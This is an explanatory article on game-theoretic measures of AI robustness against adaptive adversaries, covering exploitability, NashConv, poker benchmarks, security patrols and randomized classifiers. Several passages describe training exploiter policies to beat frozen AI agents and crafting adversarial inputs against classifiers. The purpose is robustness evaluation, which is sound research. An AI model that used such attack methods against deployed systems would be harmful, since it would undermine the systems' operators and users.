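# Game-theoretic measures of how robust AI systems are to adaptive adversaries

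## Games, strategies and adaptive adversaries

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. AI researchers use it to measure how robust a system is against an adaptive adversary, an opponent that chooses its strategy based on what it knows or learns about the system. Most evaluations instead run the system on a fixed set of tests, or against a fixed pool of opponents, and average the scores. That average is informative about how the system performs against opponents who behave the same way whatever system they face, but it is a poor guide to performance against an opponent who has studied the system and looks for its weak points.

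An opponent trained to beat a particular system can win much more often than an ordinary opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) measured this difference in *Adversarial Policies*, using a simulated contest between two humanoid robots. A runner wins by reaching a finish line, and a blocker wins by preventing it. The runner's neural network had learned through self-play, which here meant hundreds of millions of steps of practice against earlier versions of its opponent. The ordinary blocker beat it in 47% of games. The researchers then kept the runner's network fixed and trained a new blocker solely to beat it. The new blocker won 86% of games after less than 3% as much training, and it never stood up. It fell over and lay in positions that led the runner's network to choose bad movements. Collapsing was not enough by itself, since a blocker that exerted no control over its body won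 less than 1% of games.

They also tried a runner that could not see where the blocker was. This runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games but lost to the ordinary blocker in 78%, compared with 47% for the runner that could see. Neither runner is better against both blockers, so ranking them from weak to strong would be misleading. Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure and is small enough to calculate by hand.

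### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook, use these payoffs for rock-paper-scissors. The numbers belong to the player who chooses the row:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
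| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The column player receives the negative of each entry, so the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. A game with this property is called zero-sum, and any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

A strategy, which AI researchers usually call a policy, is a rule for what a player does in every situation it can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one such situation. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty. A mixed strategy picks an action at random, with a set probability for each, and its payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

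Suppose a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, an opponent who plays rock earns 0 on average, because its losses to paper cancel its wins over scissors. Paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼, and scissors earns ¼ − ½ = −¼. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given, fixed strategy. An attacker who knows the program's probabilities does not need to randomise, because a game of this form always has a best response that uses a single action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that, against a fixed opponent, the payoff of a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so no mixture can beat its best action.

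The best response also depends on the strategy set, which is all the strategies the evaluator allows the opponent to use. If the opponent may play only rock and scissors, the most it can earn against the same program is 0, so the measurement doesn't detect the weakness even though the program still has it.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. Against that mixture all three actions earn 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium. The proof defines an adjustment that takes any collection of mixed strategies and shifts probability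 towards actions that would have earned their player more. The adjustment is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves some collection unchanged. In that collection, no player could have earned more with a different action, so it is an equilibrium.

### The minimax theorem

An equilibrium strategy sounds like something that is only good against an opponent who also plays its part of the equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games it is much better than that, because of a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when it plays the mixed strategy x and the second player plays y. In a finite two-player zero-sum game,

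max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v

On the left, the first player commits to a mixed strategy and the second player, knowing it, picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, the second player commits and the first replies. With pure strategies, the player who replies has the advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever reveals a pure choice first loses, so the left side would be −1 and the middle would be 1. Randomising removes the gap, and both become 0. The common value v, called the game value, is the expected payoff that the first player can secure by optimal play.

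Shoham and Leyton-Brown derive the theorem from the existence of an equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the first player plays x\*, the second plays y\*, and the first player's payoff is v. Because y\* is a best response to x\* and the second player gains exactly what the first loses, no reply to x\* can push the first player's payoff below v, so the left side of the equation is at least v. Because x\* is a best response to y\*, no strategy earns the first player more than v against y\*, so the left side is also at most v. Exchanging the players' roles shows that the middle also equals v.

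The safety of an equilibrium strategy follows from the first half of that argument. Playing x\* earns at least v on average against every opponent, even one who knows x\*, as long as the random draws stay secret. The player does not have to predict the opponent or assume that it is rational. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, accordingly distinguish solving a game from defeating the top human players. A winning record against champions shows only how a strategy performs against those champions. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, add that match results give only a relative ranking, which can change with the population of players, whereas the game value is a fixed reference point.

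Safety has a price, though. The equal mixture earns 0 even against someone who always plays rock, where paper would win every time.

The guarantee also depends on the game having two players and being zero-sum. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a couple who want to see a film together but prefer different films. The wife gets 2 if both go to her favourite, 1 if both go to his, and 0 if they go separately. Both choosing her favourite is an equilibrium, but her equilibrium strategy earns 0 if the husband goes to the other film. A mixed strategy would have secured her an average of ⅔ whatever he did. The guarantee can also fail when there are infinitely many pure strategies, because some zero-sum games of this kind have no value.

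### Sequential games and hidden information

Most games of interest unfold over many moves. Game theorists draw them as a game tree, in which each branching point is a player's decision or a chance event, such as a deal of cards, and each end point gives the payoffs. A player's strategy must specify a choice at every one of that player's decision points, including those the game may never reach. In an example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, a brother proposes one of three ways to split two presents, and his sister accepts or rejects. He has three pure strategies, while she has eight because she needs an answer to each of the three proposals, although she will hear only one.

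When players cannot see everything, a player must also use the same rule in all positions that the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. A group of such positions is called an information set. Kuhn poker, for example, is a three-card game that theorists use as a test case. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, in which case the first player folds or calls. A first player holding the queen does not know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two positions form one information set.

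Garrido-Merchán counts twelve information sets in the game, six for each player. Each set offers two actions, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. The game value for the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand, so even a perfect first player loses slightly on average. A small loss is therefore not evidence of a weak strategy, and it makes more sense to compare results with the game value than with zero.

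The number of pure strategies grows rapidly with the size of a game. Bowling and colleagues note that Leduc hold'em, with six cards and 288 information sets, has more than 10⁸⁶ of them. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the smallest poker variant that people play competitively, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Nobody can list the pure strategies of games this large, let alone assign a probability to each. The practical alternative is a behavioural strategy, which gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set. The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it has seen and done, can achieve the same results with a behavioural strategy as by randomising over pure strategies.

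A strategy has to cover every information set, including those that ordinary play never reaches, because the opponent's moves help determine which ones come up. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker usually faces opponents who always open with a bet. Against them, it never reaches the three information sets that follow a check, so its average score does not reflect how it would play there. A different opponent can reach one of these information sets simply by checking.

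### A trained network as a strategy

A neural network that chooses actions is a strategy in this sense. Its input is what the system has observed and done so far, which corresponds to an information set, and its output is a probability for each available action. Nobody has to write the strategy out, because running the network on an input gives the probabilities for that situation. The network also returns probabilities for situations that never arose in training, and these are part of the strategy whether or not they are sensible. The contorted blocker won in such situations. Gleave and colleagues found that it produced patterns of activity inside the runner's network quite unlike those that normal opponents produced.

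If the network receives only the latest observation or a shortened history, it cannot distinguish some situations that a player with full memory could tell apart. It is still a strategy, but from a more limited class, and perfect recall no longer holds.

Freezing the network, which means fixing its weights so that it no longer learns, changes the opponent's task fundamentally. The opponent no longer faces another player whose choices it must anticipate. It faces an environment that responds to its actions with fixed probabilities. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the opponent does a and the system does b, and let π(b | s) be the probability that the frozen system does b in state s. From the opponent's side, the chance of reaching s′ after doing a is

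P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Once the system is frozen, its behaviour is part of the opponent's environment. The opponent then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent that acts in a series of states and collects rewards. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policy in this process is exactly a best response to the frozen system. If the system keeps a memory between moves, the result still holds as long as that memory counts as part of the state. An opponent that cannot observe the memory has to infer it from the system's behaviour. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out a similar complication when the opponent faces a policy drawn at random from several fixed ones. The opponent cannot see which policy was drawn, but the history of play provides evidence about it.

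This reduction makes worst-case testing practical. Any method for training a single agent can be used to train an exploiter, an opponent designed to do as well as it can against one fixed system. The system's exploitability is how far a perfect exploiter pushes its result below the game value. The exploiter in the robot contest needed no access to the runner's weights. It only observed the runner's actions and learned by trial and error which of its own actions worked. Attackers can face fixed systems in practice too. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

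### Adaptation before play and during play

The word "adaptive" has two meanings, and the mathematics differs between them. An adversary that adapts before play studies a frozen system, settles on a strategy and then uses it. The strategy stays the same from one game to the next, but it is a complete rule, so it can include a different reply to everything the system might do. The new blocker in the robot contest was an adversary of this type, and it approximated the ideal strategy, which is the best response.

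An adversary that adapts during play revises its strategy over a series of games, in response to a system that may itself be changing. Researchers in online learning, the study of systems that learn while they act, have long distinguished adversaries that react to the learner from those that do not. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives weather prediction as a case where the other side does not react, and competition in the stock market as a case where it does. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives a formal version of the reactive case, in which the adversary's strategy in each game is a fixed function of the strategies that the learner used in the last m games. Once the learner has used the same strategy for m games in a row, the adversary's response stops changing. If that response is a best response, the adversary is now playing as one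 that adapted before play would have played from the first game.

The reduction to a single-agent problem no longer works while both sides keep changing. The probabilities P(s′ | s, a) shift from game to game, so the usual convergence guarantees for a learning agent no longer apply, as Garrido-Merchán notes. The system is also harder to judge in hindsight, because the adversary would have reacted differently to another strategy, and its past moves don't reveal what that strategy would have earned. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues on these grounds that regret, the usual performance measure for such learners, loses much of its meaning.

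The line between the two cases depends partly on what counts as one game. A system that updates itself by a fixed rule after every game is not frozen between games. But if the whole series counts as one game, the update rule is itself a strategy, with the current weights as its memory. An adversary could in principle look for a best response to that rule, which might involve losing early games on purpose to teach the system a bad habit.

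## Exploitability: the loss to a worst-case opponent

A strategy's exploitability is how far its average payoff falls below the game value when the opponent plays a best response. It measures how much worse the strategy does than optimal play when the opponent knows the strategy completely.

Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. An opponent who always plays rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per round. Always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Paper is the best response, and the player loses 0.3 a round to it. The game value is 0, so the exploitability is 0.3.

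In general, if the first player uses the strategy x,

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y)

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues used this definition to grade poker programs in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the game value v, and it is zero for strategies that guarantee exactly v. Subtracting the guaranteed payoff from v accounts for an unfavourable seat, such as the first seat in Kuhn poker, where v is −1/18.

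### NashConv and the unknown game value

The definition seems to require the game value, which nobody knows for most large games. Evaluators get around this by measuring the system in both seats. Suppose it plays x when it goes first and y when it goes second. The second player's game value is −v, and its worst-case payoff is the negative of the most that a first player can earn against y. Adding the two exploitabilities gives

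[ v − min over y′ of u(x, y′) ] + [ max over x′ of u(x′, y) − v ] = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

The game value cancels, leaving the payoff of a best response to y plus the payoff of a best response to x. This sum is called NashConv, and an evaluator can compute it without solving the game. If both seats play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, NashConv is 0.6. If the system alternates between seats and meets a best response in each, its average loss per game, relative to optimal play, is half of NashConv.

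In Kuhn poker, the two seats have different game values, which cancel when exploitability is averaged over both seats. A player who always checks and always folds to a bet loses one chip per hand to an opponent who always bets. This player's exploitability is 17/18 in the first seat, where the game value is −1/18, and 19/18 in the second seat, where the game value is 1/18. The average is 1, which equals the player's loss per hand and can be found without knowing the game values.

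The two best-response payoffs also bound the game value v, which must lie between the minimum and the maximum on the right-hand side. For heads-up limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues used a nearly optimal strategy to show that the dealer's value is between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. The width of that interval is the strategy's NashConv.

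*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, defines NashConv slightly differently, as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. In two-player zero-sum games the total is the same, because the players' current payoffs cancel. The individual terms can differ, though, and the amount a player could gain by switching is a poor guide to how exploitable that player is. For example, if the player with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 meets an opponent who uses the equal mixture, the player gains nothing by switching, since every action earns 0 against the equal mixture, but the opponent could gain 0.3.

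A pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, if neither player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The two gains then add up to at most 2ε, so neither strategy's exploitability can exceed 2ε.

### Sums and averages

Researchers use "exploitability" for several different quantities, and published numbers can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone. *OpenSpiel* divides NashConv, the sum of the players' gains, by the number of players, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). With the rock-paper-scissors player above in both seats, the result is 0.3. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses the word for the sum itself, which is 0.6. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) divides the larger of the two players'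 gains by the payoff range. Payoffs here run from −1 to 1, so the score would be 0.15.

The definition of an ε-equilibrium also varies. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) requires the sum of the two players' gains to be at most ε, so a strategy pair that is a 0.3-equilibrium by *OpenSpiel*'s definition is only a 0.6-equilibrium by this one.

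A poker player who always folds is a convenient check on which measure a paper reports. Johanson and colleagues give this player's exploitability in Texas hold'em as 0.75 big blinds per game, and Timbers and colleagues give its NashConv as 1.50. Both figures are correct, because NashConv adds the losses from the two seats while exploitability averages them. The reproduction study *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) had to convert the original results to a common measure before comparing them.

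### Why match results mislead

A match against one opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response does at least as well as that opponent, but the bound can be very loose. Timbers and colleagues matched two programs in Leduc hold'em. One played a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium through repeated self-play, and had an exploitability of about 0.00001. The other had learned with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method that is not known for finding equilibria in games with hidden information.

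CFR+, a nearly perfect opponent, won an average of 0.72 per game against the A2C program. A2C's NashConv was 4.78, which is the total for two seats, so a best response would have won an average of 2.39 per game. CFR+ therefore won only 30% of what a best response would have won. A program that chooses its actions uniformly at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so by this measure A2C played slightly worse than random. The share that CFR+ wins depends on the game. In Liar's dice, a bluffing game, it won more than four fifths of the possible winnings from another A2C program.

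Stronger programs show the same pattern. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, whose matches had suggested that several were about equally good. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
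| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper beat Hyperborean.IRO even though it was more than twice as exploitable. Both exploitabilities are large for the game, since professionals aim to win about 50 from a weaker player.

Match results can also fail to show that a program has become more exploitable. Bowling and colleagues compared successive versions of Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition program. Between 2008 and 2009, its exploitability rose from 267 to 441 thousandths, while its average loss to a nearly optimal opponent fell from 22.5 to 18.9, a change within the margin of error.

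Agents trained with recent learning methods can still win in direct play while being more exploitable than the agents they beat. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compared five training methods in a small version of Battleship. One method beat all the others in direct play, but its estimated NashConv was 1.169, the second highest of the five, while the lowest was 0.817. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the exact ranking means little, but the gap between 1.169 and 0.817 is too large for that variation to explain. In the card game Goofspiel, two methods split their matches almost evenly, at 49.7% to 50.3%, but had estimated NashConvs of 0.168 and 0.356. All these estimates come from trained opponents, which may have missed better responses, so the true values could be higher.

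Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, reports a similar gap in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. A new program that searches ahead during play was about even in matches with ByteRL, the reigning champion program. Opponents trained specifically against each program won 90% of games against ByteRL and 62% against the new program. Some of this 28-point difference may come from extra information, because the new program knew which cards were in the opponent's deck when it played the trained opponents but had to guess them in its matches with ByteRL.

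### Weak opponents

An unexploitable strategy may not win much against a bad player. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability gains nothing on average against a player who always plays rock, even though that player's strategy has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in the game.

Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, measured how much an equilibrium strategy fails to win from flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em. Their most reckless opponent, which raised far too often, was exploitable for 1.26 big blinds per hand, but the equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 from it. This gap arose because they built their opponents by starting from an equilibrium and changing its probabilities only where it already mixed between actions. A player mixes in equilibrium only between actions that do equally well against the other side's equilibrium strategy, so shifting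 weight among them doesn't change the player's expected result against that strategy. To win much more from the reckless player, an opponent would have to depart from equilibrium play.

StratFormer, a neural network that tracks the opponent's habits and adjusts to them, won 0.839 per hand from the same player. But adjusting hurt its results against an opponent that called slightly too often, where it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy would have done on the same cards.

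A system that draws inferences from its opponent's actions also gives the opponent a way to mislead it. In poker, an adversary can bet so as to make the system guess its hidden cards wrongly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and improve game-playing programs. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability in Leduc hold'em from 0.91 to 1.21.

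Which property matters more depends on the opponents a program will face. PULPO, the second most exploitable program in the table above, won the part of the 2010 competition that rewarded total winnings against the whole field. That is a good result if PULPO will face that field, but it gives little assurance against an opponent who studies PULPO first.

### Win-or-lose games

Exploitability distinguishes well between poker programs, because poker payoffs come in many sizes and both the cards and the players' choices are partly random, but it barely distinguishes between chess programs. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, that perfect play leads to a draw, and that a program always makes the same move in the same position. If any sequence of moves beats the program, an opponent who knows the sequence can repeat it in every game, so the program's exploitability is 1. Timbers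 and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one such weakness gets the same score as a program that always resigns.

Nearly every program has the maximum exploitability, so the measure can show whether a program is beatable but cannot rank the beatable ones. Random play reduces this problem somewhat, because a program that chooses moves randomly can score below the maximum. If its random choices lead it into a losing line in only a tenth of its games, and the opponent can do no better than draw the rest, its exploitability is 0.1.

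Randomness in a game doesn't always protect agents from exploitation. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested agents that play competitive Pokémon, where chance affects many moves. The best agent won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Yet exploiters trained against the strongest agents won about 100% of their games after 3 million training steps. The exploitability score alone would not distinguish these agents from beginners. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training the exploiter needed, which can distinguish systems with the same exploitability.

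### Flaws too small to see

Exploitability takes the worst case over opponents, but it averages over luck. A best response can lose any particular game, and it can stay behind for a long time if the flaw is small. Bowling and colleagues used this fact to decide when a poker strategy is close enough to perfect. They imagined someone who plays the best response without a single error, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. The number of hands is

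N = 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000

The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The average over N independent hands has a standard deviation of 5/√N, or about 0.00064. In a normal distribution, an outcome lands at least 1.64 standard deviations above its mean one time in twenty. The threshold is therefore

1.64 × 5/√N ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per game

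Bowling and colleagues treat a poker strategy as essentially perfect if its exploitability is below one thousandth of a big blind per game. Their own strategy is just under this threshold, at 0.000986. A strategy with an exploitability of about one thousandth would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing ahead after a lifetime of games against its worst possible opponent.

The threshold is more a convention than a sharp limit of detection. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would detect a flaw of exactly 0.00105 in about half of such lifetimes. Larger flaws show up quickly. If the standard deviation stays near 5, the 2009 version of Hyperborean, exploitable for 0.441 big blinds, would reach the same one-in-twenty chance of being ahead after about 350 hands, or less than two hours at the imagined pace.

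The same arithmetic partly explains why matches are unreliable. Even after 100,000 games, a 95% confidence interval for the average result per game extends about 0.031 big blinds on either side. Most of the programs that Bowling and colleagues studied lost less than that per game to a nearly optimal opponent.

### What low exploitability guarantees

A strategy with exploitability ε earns at least v − ε on average against every opponent, provided that its random draws stay secret. This guarantee is stronger than any number of matches could support, and it depends on four premises.

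*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that exploitability is traditionally defined only for two-player zero-sum games, and extends the definition to games with more players. NashConv can also be computed for these games, but it considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so a low value no longer means that a player is safe from opponents who change together. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them, and nobody pays if all three match. When everyone chooses at random with equal probabilities, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so NashConv is zero. But if two players switch to always playing heads, the third, still choosing at random, pays 2 in half the rounds and so loses 1 per round on average.

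The payoffs must also be zero-sum, because only then is the opponent's best response sure to be the most damaging thing it can do.

The third premise is that the strategy stays fixed. An exploitability value applies to one complete strategy, and retraining the system or giving it more time to compute produces a different one. Rubin's program, for example, samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards before each turn. The trained opponent won 62% of games against it when it used 16 samples and 69% when it used 64. The version that played under competition conditions used up to 384 samples, and nobody has measured its exploitability.

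Evaluators must measure exploitability in the game the system will actually play. Johanson and colleagues examined programs that solve a simplified version of poker, in which similar hands are treated as identical, and then play the full game. As the solving algorithm ran, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling. In the full game, it fell quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily, so further computation was making the strategy worse in the full game. Errors in the model can also reduce exploitability by accident. Strategies that they computed with a 7% bonus added to the winner's payoff were exploitable for 227 thousandths of a big blind in the full game, compared with 235 for the strategy computed with the correct payoffs.

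A small difference in the rules can decide whether a weakness counts. Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat a strong Go program by reaching final positions with dead stones still on the board. The exploiter won under the computer's scoring rule, but human players would have removed the dead stones before counting and given the same games to the program.

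## What the adversary can see and when it moves

Exploitability assumes an opponent who knows a strategy's probabilities but cannot see its random draws. If the opponent knows more or less than this, the same system can get a very different score. The game of matching pennies shows how much the score can change. A defender and an attacker each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the defender pays the attacker 1, and if they differ, the attacker pays the defender 1. Suppose the defender chooses heads with probability p.

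Suppose a defender places a coin heads up with probability p, then loses 1 if the attacker picks the same side and earns 1 otherwise. An attacker who knows only these rules has to guess. If it guesses heads half the time, the defender earns 0 on average whatever p is. The defender can average more than 0 only if the guesses are biased and it predicts the bias. An attacker who knows p picks the likelier side, so the defender earns −|2p − 1| on average, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is ½. An attacker who sees the coin before choosing always matches it, so the defender loses 1 every round whatever p is.

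| What the attacker knows | Defender's payoff at p = 0.7 | Defender's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules (guesses at random) | 0 | 0 |
| The probabilities | −0.4 | 0 |
| The actual draw | −1 | −1 |

A defender who picks each option with equal probability can publish those probabilities without helping the attacker, but it loses the whole benefit of randomising if the attacker learns the actual pick before moving. The attacker can learn it without spying on the system. A program that starts every game from the same random seed makes the same "random" choices in the same situations, so an attacker who has played it before can predict them.

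### The value of committing first

Game theorists call a player who commits to a strategy first the leader, and the player who observes the commitment and then responds the follower. The leader's Stackelberg value is the payoff it gets from its best commitment:

Stackelberg value = max over x of u₁(x, b(x))

Here u₁ is the leader's payoff and b(x) is the follower's best response to x. If several responses are equally good for the follower, it is usually assumed to pick the one the leader prefers. The follower sees the mixed strategy x but not the action drawn from it.

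In a two-player zero-sum game, the follower's best response is also the one that hurts the leader most. The Stackelberg value is therefore the left side of the minimax theorem, which equals the game value v, so a leader who can randomise loses nothing by going first.

When the game is not zero-sum, a player may actually gain by being observed. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give this example, in which each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

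| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player should choose a, which gives it 1 more than b in either column. The column player then chooses c, and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits to playing a with probability p, the column player expects p from c and 1 − p from d, so it is willing to choose d as long as p is at most ½. The row player then gets 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on average, which reaches 2.5 at p = ½. With p = 0.49, the row player still gets 2.49 and d is strictly better for the column player, so the result hardly depends on how ties are broken.

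The leader's Stackelberg value is at least as high as its payoff in any Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. But the value is not a worst-case guarantee. If the column player chose c anyway, out of spite or because it never saw the commitment, the equal mixture would earn the row player only 0.5, whereas always playing a secures at least 1.

### Patrols that an attacker can watch

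Security agencies have used Stackelberg games to plan patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two such systems. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS assigns armed marshals to US flights. The agency commits to a probability for each possible schedule, and an attacker may watch for weeks before choosing a target.

Suppose one dog team can guard either of two terminals. An attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the attacked terminal is unguarded, the defender loses 3 at the large terminal or 1 at the small one, and the attacker gains the same amount. Guarding the large terminal with probability ¾ makes the expected loss ¾ at both terminals, and no other mixture does better against an attacker who knows the probabilities. If the attacker can also find out where the team is today, the best plan is to guard the large terminal every day and lose 1 at the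 small one. Keeping the daily roster secret therefore reduces the expected loss by ¼ per attack.

Real security games are usually not zero-sum, since an attacker may care about publicity or the cost of the operation. The agency then has to estimate the attacker's payoffs, and it may not know whether the attacker has watched the patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that it often doesn't matter whether the attacker has watched. If a patrol unit that can cover a group of targets could also cover any part of that group, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy for the game in which the attacker doesn't watch. The condition holds at the airport, where each unit covers one place at a time, but it may not hold for air marshals, who have to fly back to where they started. In randomly generated games without the condition, the optimal commitment was still almost always an equilibrium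 strategy, but this often failed once the attacker could hit several targets at once.

### Classifiers and their attackers

An image classifier also commits first. Its developers train it and release it, and an attacker then looks for small changes to an image that make it give the wrong label. The developers' problem is

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ, x′, y) ] }

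where θ is the classifier's weights, x an image, y its correct label, ε the largest change allowed and L the loss. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the quantity in braces is the adversarial risk, the error rate under the best possible attack. Adversarial training, the standard defence, approximates this problem by training the network on attacked images.

If the attacker must instead fix its changes before the developers choose the classifier, the classifier does at least as well. The difference between the two results is called the duality gap. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with points on a line. Half of the data are "minus" points at 0. The other half are "plus" points, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. Classifier A labels points "plus" only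 to the left of −½, and classifier B only to the right of ½.

The attacker can defeat A by moving the minus points to −1 and the plus points to 0, and it can defeat B by moving the minus points to 1 instead, so each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1. If the system tosses a fair coin between A and B for each input, the attacker has to move each minus point left or right without knowing which classifier the system will use, and it succeeds half the time. Both classifiers still misclassify the plus points at 0, so the risk falls to ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. If the attacker commits first and moves the minus points left or right at random, A and B each have a risk of ¾ as well. The gap is therefore ¼ for a deterministic choice between A and B and zero for a randomised one. Meunier and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the loss, that the gap is always zero when both sides can randomise.

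Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had reached a stronger conclusion for two-class problems in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for the changes it makes. Such an attacker moves only points that can cross the classifier's boundary. This empties a strip beside the boundary of points from one class, so the classifier would do better to give that strip the other label, and the attacker would then do better to change its attack. So no pair of deterministic strategies is stable, and for every deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case.

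### How much randomising gains

The coin toss between A and B looks less impressive when other classifiers are allowed. A classifier that always answers "minus" has a risk of only ½. Nothing can guarantee a lower risk, because the attacker can move every point to 0, where the two classes are indistinguishable.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this pattern is general when there are two classes and the attacker is not penalised for changing inputs. Thresholding turns any randomised classifier into a deterministic one, which answers "plus" whenever the probability of "plus" exceeds the threshold. In the usual cases, the randomised classifier's risk is exactly the average of the risks over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier with no higher risk. In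 the example, thresholds below ½ give a classifier with a risk of 1, and higher ones give the classifier that always answers "minus", with a risk of ½. The average is ¾, which matches the randomised classifier's risk. This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues, who penalise the attacker for changing inputs.

The better deterministic classifier may not be one that the developers can build, however. In another example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, the best straight-line classifier has a risk of ⅓, while an equal mixture of two straight-line classifiers has a risk of ¼. They explain such gains with the formula

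risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − expected matching penny gap

The gap at a data point is the attacker's highest probability of fooling the drawn member if it sees the draw, minus its highest probability if it must choose a change without seeing the draw. The gap therefore measures how much the defender gains by hiding the draw. An attacker who sees the draw can tailor its change to that member, so the risk against it equals the average risk of the members. With A and B, the gap is ½ at the minus points and 0 at the plus points. Its average of ¼ accounts for the fall in risk from 1 to ¾.

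With three or more classes, randomising can help even if the developers are free to choose any deterministic classifier. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct data for which randomising significantly reduces the best achievable risk. They also identify three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help.

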